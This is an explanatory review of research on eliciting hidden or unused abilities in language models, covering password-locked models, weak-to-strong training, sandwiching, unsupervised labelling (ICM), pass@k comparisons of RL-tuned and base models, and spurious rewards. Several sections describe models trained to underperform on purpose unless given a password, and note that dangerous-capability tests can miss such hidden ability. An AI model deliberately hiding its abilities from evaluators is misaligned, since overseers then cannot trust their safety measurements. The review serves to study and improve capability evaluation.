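Suppose raters with no medical training pick the better of two medical answers 60% of the time, and a model finetuned on physicians' choices picks it 85% of the time. If the same model reaches 70% when finetuned on the raters' choices, its performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60)/(85 − 60), or 0.4. A PGR of 0 would mean that the model matched its raters, and a PGR of 1 would mean that it did as well as when it was finetuned on the physicians' choices.

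PGR depends on both the method and the ceiling. If the physicians' labels had produced a ceiling of only 75%, the same score of 70% would give a PGR of 0.67. Any ceiling measured this way is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a PGR of 1 doesn't prove that the method elicited the model's full ability.

### Abilities locked behind a password

The most direct way to know a model's full ability is to hide an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) finetuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password measures the full ability. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password by finetuning the locked models on good answers to a small number of problems.

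| Task | Problems | Locked model | Good answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B (code) | often one |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B (maths) | often one |
| Explaining a bug | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B (code) | few, but score stayed below the ceiling |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | a few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed far more examples, probably because each one contains little information. A choice among four equally likely options carries only 2 bits, while a whole program shows in hundreds of places which of the model's two ways of writing the tester wants.

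The bug explanations fell short for a different reason, which was the quality of the reference answers used for elicitation. The researchers had trained the unlocked behaviour partly by reinforcement learning, which produced better explanations than those reference answers. When they finetuned the locked model on answers from the unlocked behaviour instead, it came very close to the ceiling.

Worse demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. Finetuning on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability, and adding more of these answers didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this matters for real safety tests. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by finetuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and a low score after such training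 is weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks those abilities.

Good demonstrations also worked beyond their own subject. Finetuning on one category of maths problems unlocked the other categories, and finetuning on maths helped unlock programming in a model locked on both. This usually held even when each subject had its own password. But examples from a subject that wasn't locked did little, so a tester can't assume that good examples from any one subject will unlock everything.

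### When testers can only mark answers

People can sometimes check an answer, for example by running a program, even when nobody can write a good one. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one version, called expert iteration, the locked model attempts 640 problems and is then finetuned on its 64 best answers. This cycle repeats 50 times.

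Training can build only on correct answers that the model sometimes writes, so the result depends on how often the model is correct at the start. If the locked model solves 15% of the problems, it produces about 96 correct answers per round, and all 64 answers that the software keeps are correct. If it solves 1%, about 6 of the 64 are correct and the rest are wrong answers chosen at random.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and bug explanations, provided that the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It did worse on maths, where the weak model, Pythia-1B, rarely found a solution. It couldn't recover the ability of a model trained to output random tokens unless it saw the password. Training on some mediocre demonstrations first often raised the score in fewer steps.

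*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, adds prompting and steering to the comparison. It tests ordinary password-locked models and a more robust kind made with circuit breaking, which trains a network to disrupt its own internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming, only finetuning brought it out in the more robust models. Someone who could prompt those models but not finetune them would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the programming ability.

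### Whether a planted gap resembles a natural one

These experiments test elicitation methods. They can't show how much ability an ordinary model leaves unused, because the researchers decided how much to hide.

In some ways, the planted gaps are probably easier to close than natural ones. The locked models had just learned to do the task well, so the good behaviour was recent and distinct, while a model that has only read about blood clots may have no behaviour that is as well developed. The locks also weakened easily. In two of the four tasks, finetuning a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised its score, even though those answers contained nothing worth learning. Jain and colleagues had already found that finetuning tends to make shallow changes that further training can undo.

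To check this last point, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to a string of digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it through finetuning, but the total was still small.

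A gap that researchers train into a model may be harder to close by prompting than a natural one. The team trained the multiple-choice model to answer poorly unless the prompt contained a password, even if the prompt included a correctly solved example. GPT-3 had no such training, so a prompt's failure on the password-locked model is weak evidence that it would fail on an ordinary model. A more basic difference is that the password proves that some prompt brings out the locked model's full ability, and nobody has such a proof for medical advice.

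When researchers deliberately make a model perform below its known ability, a method's failure to restore that ability is more informative than its success. If reinforcement learning can't find a skill that the researchers know is there, a developer shouldn't take a similar failure on an ordinary model as evidence that the skill is missing. Success shows that the method can work when the model has already fully learned a good behaviour and only has to be made to use it.

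### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues limited the teacher rather than the strong model. They finetuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and finetuned a much larger base model on those labels, including the mistakes. The small model stands in for raters who understand less than the model they train. To estimate the large model's full ability, they finetuned the same base model on correct labels instead. Pretraining GPT-4, the largest model in the series, took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

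| Task | PGR with plain finetuning on weak labels | Improvement from the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tests | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | up to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | large, when intermediate models pass the labels on |
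| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | still far from the ceiling |

The students did better than their teachers in almost every case, even though training rewarded them for copying. If a teacher's mistakes have no simple pattern, the easiest rule that fits most of its labels may be the correct one. The strong student already has a good representation of, say, whether a review is favourable, but not of how its tiny teacher gets reviews wrong. In line with this, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

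The students still copied some of their teachers' errors, learning the task first and the errors later in training. On the classification tests, stopping at the best moment would have made the performance gap recovered (PGR) 15 percentage points higher than it was at the end of training, but only someone with the correct answers could identify that moment.

The method that worked best on the classification tests adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's. In simplified form, this is the same as training on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's rounded prediction. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student predicts that it is probably true, which the method rounds up to 100%. With equal weights, the target is 65%, which still favors the student's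 answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

This method is risky when the student is confidently wrong, and it helped little or hurt performance when teacher and student were close in size. Passing labels up through models of intermediate size worked well for chess but gave only small gains on the classification tests and none on the preference task.

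That task matters most for the argument about unused abilities because it is what the reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude from the poor result that plain RLHF will probably work badly once models know much more than their raters. But the ceiling in this task is agreement with human preferences, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 judged the answers better than the people who compared them.

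The classification results are weaker evidence of hidden ability. On seven of these tests, the team also gave the models five correctly labeled examples in the prompt. On many of these tests, this worked about as well as finetuning for the largest models. The ability was therefore already easy to elicit with ordinary prompting, and the experiment mainly shows that finetuning on flawed labels can elicit it too.

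Burns and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. The pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, and knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit.

### People working with a model they can't check

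Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, with people as the weak teachers. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU. They also answered questions about 5,000-word stories from a test called QuALITY, with only five minutes for each question. They could chat with an assistant of 52 billion weights that often made mistakes.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
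| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best automatic method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and used the version that a preference model scored highest. People with no special knowledge scored about 10 points higher by talking to the model. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking the question itself, and they asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. They learned to trust the facts it gave but not its arithmetic. With the stories, they asked for quotations that they could look up.

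Some or all of the 10 points may come from what the person knew, rather than from knowledge that the model had and ordinary prompts missed. If the person and the model each answer 57.2% of the exam questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 82% of the time. The same figure for QuALITY is 79%. Both are higher than the scores that people reached with the model. Someone who was good at choosing between their own answer and the model's could therefore have reached 75% without drawing anything new out of the model. The participants' notes suggest that they did more than choose, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

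The experiment also had only ten participants. Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model, so the researchers excluded one person from each task who did far better without help than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This was reasonable, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The combined votes of the four remaining MMLU participants scored 66% without the model and 78% with it. With so few questions, a 12-point difference is close to what chance could produce. The gain on QuALITY, from 50% to 86%, is much too large to be due to chance.

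Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which told them which of their tactics worked. A patient who asks about a swollen calf doesn't get this feedback. Even with the feedback, participants were too trusting. When their combined vote gave an answer the highest possible confidence, 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because they sounded plausible and nobody in the conversation knew enough to correct them.

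### Letting a model label its own examples

If flawed labels hold a model back, developers could try using no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose an algorithm for this called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It starts with a base model and a set of claims, and it looks for true-or-false labels that fit together. For a set *D* of claims *x* with labels *y*, the score is

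$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i))-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model can predict each label after reading the other claims and their labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true". α sets the balance between the two terms.

Take four claims about the traveller with the swollen calf. The first is that seeing a doctor today is better advice than waiting a week, and the second is the reverse. The third is that asking about chest pain is better than recommending a massage, and the fourth is the reverse. With invented probabilities and α at 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with, three ways of labelling them score as follows:

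| Labels | Probability of each label given the rest | Contradictory pairs | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medically sound | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| No pattern | 0.50 | 0 | −139 |
| All "true" | 0.95 | 2 | −14 |

The sound labels easily beat the patternless ones, because a model that sees three of them can infer the fourth. But the all-true labels score best, since a label that never changes is very easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing *U* alone did leave many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly:

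1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest *U*.
4. Accept the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, accept it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*).
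5. Lower *T* slightly and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on keeps the search from getting stuck with its random first labels. *T* starts at 10, so a change that lowers *U* by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted in the first round. After 1,000 rounds *T* is about 1.3, and the chance is 2%. When the search ends, developers finetune the model on the labels or put them in a prompt as examples.

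Wen and colleagues compared this with training on external labels. They used Llama 3 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths test and 70 billion for the other tests.

| Test | Outside labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
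| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The outside labels were correct answers in the first three tests and crowdworkers' judgements in the last. ICM's labels worked nearly as well as the correct answers and slightly better than the crowdworkers' judgements. The blog test comes closest to a task that people can't supervise, because human annotators got only 60% of the test questions right, compared with about 80% for the model with its own labels. In the Alpaca test, each training label was one person's opinion, while each test label was the majority opinion of four people, so some of ICM's advantage may come from its labels being less noisy than one person's.

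The team also trained two assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model based on ICM labels and one with a reward model based on the kind of human labels Anthropic uses for its products. A third reward model scored both assistants, so the results show only how that model rated them. Their average scores were equal, but the ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Anthropic described in a 2025 post, a preference model rated the ICM assistant higher overall. That version used Claude 3.5 Haiku and different data, and either change could explain why the advantage disappeared.

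ICM did no better than guessing on a task that the team designed to defeat it. They counted whichever poem mentioned the sun as the better of two, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM failed because nothing the model knows about good poems would lead it to prefer those that mention the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this result. It shows that ICM and several related methods approximately maximize the joint probability of a model's answers, and that this works when the model's prior expectations are close to the process that produces the correct answers. The supervision comes from pretraining, and ICM applies it to new examples.

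### Moral judgements that chat training left out

The argument about fixed metrics predicts that ordinary tuning can leave a useful ability unchanged. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, found something similar with social bias. They combined 38 statements about human rights, such as the right to a fair hearing, with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 test statements. A model failed a test statement if it didn't affirm the right for that group. Four base models failed in 11.97% of cases on average, and their chat versions failed only slightly less often, in 9.85%. Using ICM to label the statements with the base models reduced failures to 4.1%.

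So the base models could produce much less biased answers than the chat versions normally gave. This comes close to showing that finetuning failed to elicit the models' full ability, but the test gives ICM an advantage that has little to do with moral ability. The expected answer for a given right is the same for all 213 groups. ICM searches for labels that predict one another, so it tends to label similar statements alike, which raises its score on this test. The other models judged each statement alone. A fairer comparison would let the chat models see the other statements too.

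Some answers counted as failures may also be accurate descriptions. A model that denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country could be describing their actual situation. All the models failed much less often when the statement said that people "should have" the right, which suggests that the original wording caused some of the failures.

On another moral test, a sample of everyday moral opinions from the Commonsense Norm Bank, ICM's labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models. Finetuning on these labels worked about as well as finetuning on human ones. The gains on the ETHICS benchmark depended on the kind of question. For Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Because crowdworkers supplied most of the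 answers in both collections, a high score means the model predicts common opinion well.

### What much simpler methods recover

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), including Fabien Roger, who also worked on ICM, examined how much of ICM's success depends on its algorithm. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, they found that methods that need little compute came close to ICM on most of the same tests. In one of these, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples without help, then labels them again with the first labels in its prompt. Another method removes contradictions from the model's first guesses and finetunes the model on the rest. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this second method almost matched finetuning on correct labels.

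On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored within a point of a prompt with several correctly labeled examples. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from a failure to interpret the question format.

The original prompts also had a small flaw, a space at the end. Llama's tokens for words usually include the space before them, so after a separate space the model tends to predict a number. Removing the space improved the scores. On the blog test, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from a plain prompt and about 78% with correct labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% from a plain prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why their score was higher, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. By these figures, a plain prompt elicits nearly all of the ability that had seemed hidden.

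An attempt to reproduce ICM failed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. The researchers had confirmed their settings with the original team, and others told them of similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to find it, and ICM is meant to work without them. The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem. The consistency rule there grouped answers that were all true or all false, so one obviously false answer revealed that the rest of its group was false too.

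Their most important finding for measuring the gap is that the ceiling rises with more training data. Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. With all of them, finetuning on correct labels gained about 10 more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or got worse. Nobody ran ICM on the larger sets. On GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%, ICM's 77.0% is a PGR of 0.96 if the ceiling is the original 78.1%, but only 0.71 if the ceiling is 10 points higher. Some of those 10 points may come from teaching rather than elicitation. Either way, a method that matches correct labels with one amount of training may not match them with more.

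### Labels that fit together but aren't true

The table of labels for the swollen calf left out a fourth possibility, labels that match what forum users would call good advice. A model that has read thousands of forum threads could predict these as reliably as it could predict a physician's labels. They would then score as well as the sound ones, because *U* does not measure whether labels are true.

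*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM on Llama-3.1-70B to label survey answers as people from particular countries or social groups would give them. The labels were about as useful as real survey data, with 71.7% accuracy against 71.2% on one international survey. ICM helped a great deal for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Finding a group's opinions was the goal here, but in medical advice it would be a failure, because the model would be giving people's opinions more consistently instead of its own best answer.

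*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised methods on data where a feature other than truth stands out. The methods were several kinds of probe and bootstrapping, which had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. On GSM8K, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The harm seems to depend on how noticeable the distraction is to the model.

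The results were worse with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. These methods included probes trained on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the probes would carry over to harder ones.

The methods also had problems under two other conditions that are common outside benchmarks. In one test, they had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as real records would be. The score was the probability that a random malicious example ranked as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. No method that learned from these examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained on unrelated easy questions reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, but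 only 0.67 with the smaller. The other test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many unsupervised probes, and adding easy labelled questions to unsupervised training. Both helped in some cases but not reliably. Their main worry is that such failures would go unnoticed, because people need these methods most when they have no correct answers to check against. For example, if a developer used ICM to improve medical advice that no available rater could judge, and ICM settled on popular beliefs about swollen legs, the labels would still be consistent and the model would still predict them with high confidence.

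## Comparisons of tuned models with their own base models

Developers usually still have the base model they finetuned, so they can check directly whether finetuning has hidden or damaged an ability. They give both models the same problems and look for any that only the base model solves. The outcome can depend on how many answers each model may give to each problem, and most tests allow just one.

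### One answer or many

Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.05, and finetuning changes these to 0.95 and 0. If each model answers each problem once, the tuned model's expected average score is 0.475 and the base model's is 0.175. These averages don't show that the tuned model no longer solves the second problem.

If a model instead gives *k* independent answers to a problem that it solves with probability *p*, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@k is the chance that at least one is right, averaged over *N* problems:

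$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

| Answers per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The tuned model is ahead with up to four answers, but the base model is ahead with five or more. With 64 answers, the base model solves the second problem 96% of the time, while the tuned model never solves it.

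Testers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible batches of *k* would include at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 3 correct answers out of 256, the estimated pass@64 is 0.58. With no correct answers, the estimated pass@*k* is 0 for every *k*, which means only that the model solves the problem rarely or never. A model that solves it 1% of the time would still get all 256 answers wrong in about 8% of tests.

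A high pass@k means that a model often gives at least one correct answer in k attempts, which is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Pass@k can also miss knowledge that a model has. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that a probe could detect but that never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training behind many reasoning models. In RLVR, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A maths answer must match the known solution, and code must pass a set of tests. Many researchers believed that RLVR teaches language models new ways to reason, much as reinforcement learning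 had led game-playing programs to new strategies.

For maths, the team compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that others had trained by RLVR. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no solved examples.

The RLVR models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them on every test once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Even an RLVR model that began nearly 30 points ahead lost its lead as *k* increased.

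Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, as in the two-problem example, RLVR increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved, and reduced the number it solved 10% or 20% of the time.

They conclude that the reasoning abilities of current RLVR models come from the base model and can't exceed the base model's own abilities. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RLVR model solved. They also found that the base model gave the RLVR model's solutions probabilities as high as those of its own more typical solutions, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

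Two follow-up experiments tested possible explanations. Tuned models usually give less varied answers, so the team raised the RLVR model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better. The team also added a small penalty for straying from the base model, which might be expected to protect its rarer solutions. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 became much worse. They tried only one penalty strength, so the result may not hold for other strengths, but it shows that such a penalty does not always preserve rare solutions.

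RLVR also left much of the base model's potential unused. The team trained the same model with six different algorithms, and each tuned model's pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points lower than the base model's pass@256. This is a large elicitation gap if a tester counts 256 attempts with an answer checker as a permitted method, and none of the six algorithms closed much more of it than the others.

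Finetuning on another model's work had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions generated by its much stronger R1 model, a technique called distillation. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's throughout the range tested. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation can teach new reasoning, while RLVR can't. The claim about distillation is plausible, but pass@k alone can't prove it. If the base model could already produce a correct solution once in 100,000 attempts, distillation might only have made such solutions common.

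### Lucky guesses, and training that goes further

A high pass@k may partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a 12% chance of hitting the right answer within 128 tries and a 64% chance within 1,024. A base model might outscore its tuned version because its answers vary more, which makes a lucky guess more likely.

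Yue and colleagues read solutions to the problems that each model rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one fully sound solution for 24 of them, while the RLVR model had sound solutions for 23 out of 25. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of the 6 problems that the team could judge, and the RLVR model for 4 out of 6. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the base model's advantage. The programming results also support this, because a random program will almost never pass every test.

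The results on programming and on maths problems with pictures are weaker evidence about base models, because the starting models had already been instruction-tuned and one had also been trained on R1's solutions. These comparisons show that RLVR narrowed the range of problems these models could solve, but not what the original base models could do.

It is harder to tell whether the RLVR runs were too short. The program-writing model, for example, trained on about 12,000 problems for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could make a tuned model surpass its base model. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k rose a little, but the base model still overtook the tuned one.

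Longer training could succeed by teaching the steps of a hard problem separately. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is only 2.5%. If training starts with easier problems that need just one of the steps, it can raise the success rate on each step to 90%. The model then solves the hard problem 81% of the time, even though training never rewarded a solution to it. No realistic number of samples from the base model would have shown that it could solve the problem, although it could already do each step.

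Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can if it uses a curriculum, which usually means a planned progression of problems. Such a result would be consistent with what Yue and colleagues measured in 2025, but it would contradict a general claim that the base model sets a limit. As in Li and Liu's definition, whether the two-step model counts as having learned something new depends on the sampling budget. It counts with a budget of 256 samples but not with 100,000.

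Some developers now routinely test base models with many samples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses pass@k for hard reasoning problems because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot from one sample to the next. Longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on a set of competition problems, but the developers left examples out for harder problems because examples could limit how long the model reasoned. These findings suggest that part of RLVR's advantage at *k* = 1 exists only because a base model with a bare prompt often doesn't present its answer properly.

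### Choosing likelier answers without any training

If RLVR mostly makes good answers more common, sampling differently from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method that uses only the base model's own probabilities, without training, examples or an answer checker.

The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the experiments, α = 4 worked best. With that value, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature instead does this one token at a time.

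Suppose a model can begin its reply to the traveller with "See" or "Try". "See" has probability 0.40 and always leads to "See a doctor today". "Try" has probability 0.60, split equally among three home remedies. Sampling word by word at a temperature of 0.25 raises each word's probability to the fourth power before rescaling. "See" then has a weight of 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴ for "Try", so its probability falls to 16%. Applying the same power to complete answers instead gives "See a doctor today" a weight of 0.4⁴ against 0.2⁴ for each of the three remedies, so its probability rises to 84%.

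Software can't list every possible answer to a maths problem, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens with the base model at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Keep the new version **x**′ instead of the old version **x** with probability

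$$A=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\mathbf{x}')^{\alpha}}{p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{q(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{x}')}{q(\mathbf{x}'\mid\mathbf{x})}\right\}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Here *p* is the base model's probability for the whole text so far, and *q*(**x**′|**x**) is the chance that step 2 turns **x** into **x**′. The second fraction corrects for step 2 proposing some rewrites more often than others. With enough repetitions, the method samples from the intended distribution. For a typical maths answer, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

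Karan and Du compared it with training on competition maths using GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Each score is the percentage of problems solved, with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
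| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

With power sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, the Qwen base models came within 4 points of GRPO on maths. Their answers also stayed varied. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling beat GRPO on pass@*k* (the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts) at every *k* above 1, and it matched ordinary sampling from the base model when *k* was large.

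However, much of the gain came from lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. A developer could get those 19 points by changing one setting, so ordinary sampling is a low baseline. The largest win over GRPO was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, but almost any method would have beaten it there, because GRPO had barely improved the model's maths and had made its programming worse. Phi-3.5-mini had also been instruction-tuned, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense.

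Power sampling helps when a model's most likely answers tend to be its best ones. This seems true of maths, where both GRPO and power sampling moved answers towards text that the base model gives a high probability. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model, power sampling raised the score only from 7.1 to 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 1.6 to 2.9 for its maths version. If most people online share a misconception, such as that a swollen calf only needs rest, power sampling is likely to make the model repeat it more often.

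### When random rewards work

RLVR can improve scores even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
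| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

The same rewards improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models little, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when they were rewarded for correct answers.

Random rewards shouldn't change a model on average. GRPO samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more likely and the tokens in answers with below-average rewards less likely. If the rewards are random, GRPO is as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it.

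The pushes don't quite cancel because GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. Let *r* be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and *A* the answer's advantage over the group. GRPO maximises

$$\min\left(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where "clip" replaces *r* by the nearest value in the permitted range. Once *r* is above the upper limit, further upward pushes have no effect but downward ones still do. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes work. With ε at 0.2, a rare token that started at 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, and from there it can only be pushed down. A common token that started at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so it never enters the zone where all pushes are downward. If it falls below 0.72, though, all pushes are upward. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever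 the model already does most of the time. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the reliable improvement disappeared, and different runs got better or worse by chance.

The result therefore depends on what the model usually does before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 before training. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote its own prediction of the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

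Llama and OLMo2-7B rarely or never wrote code, so they had no coding habit to strengthen. A finetuned version of OLMo 2 used code in 98% of its answers, but strengthening that habit could only lower its accuracy, because it got 21% of its answers with code right, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language.

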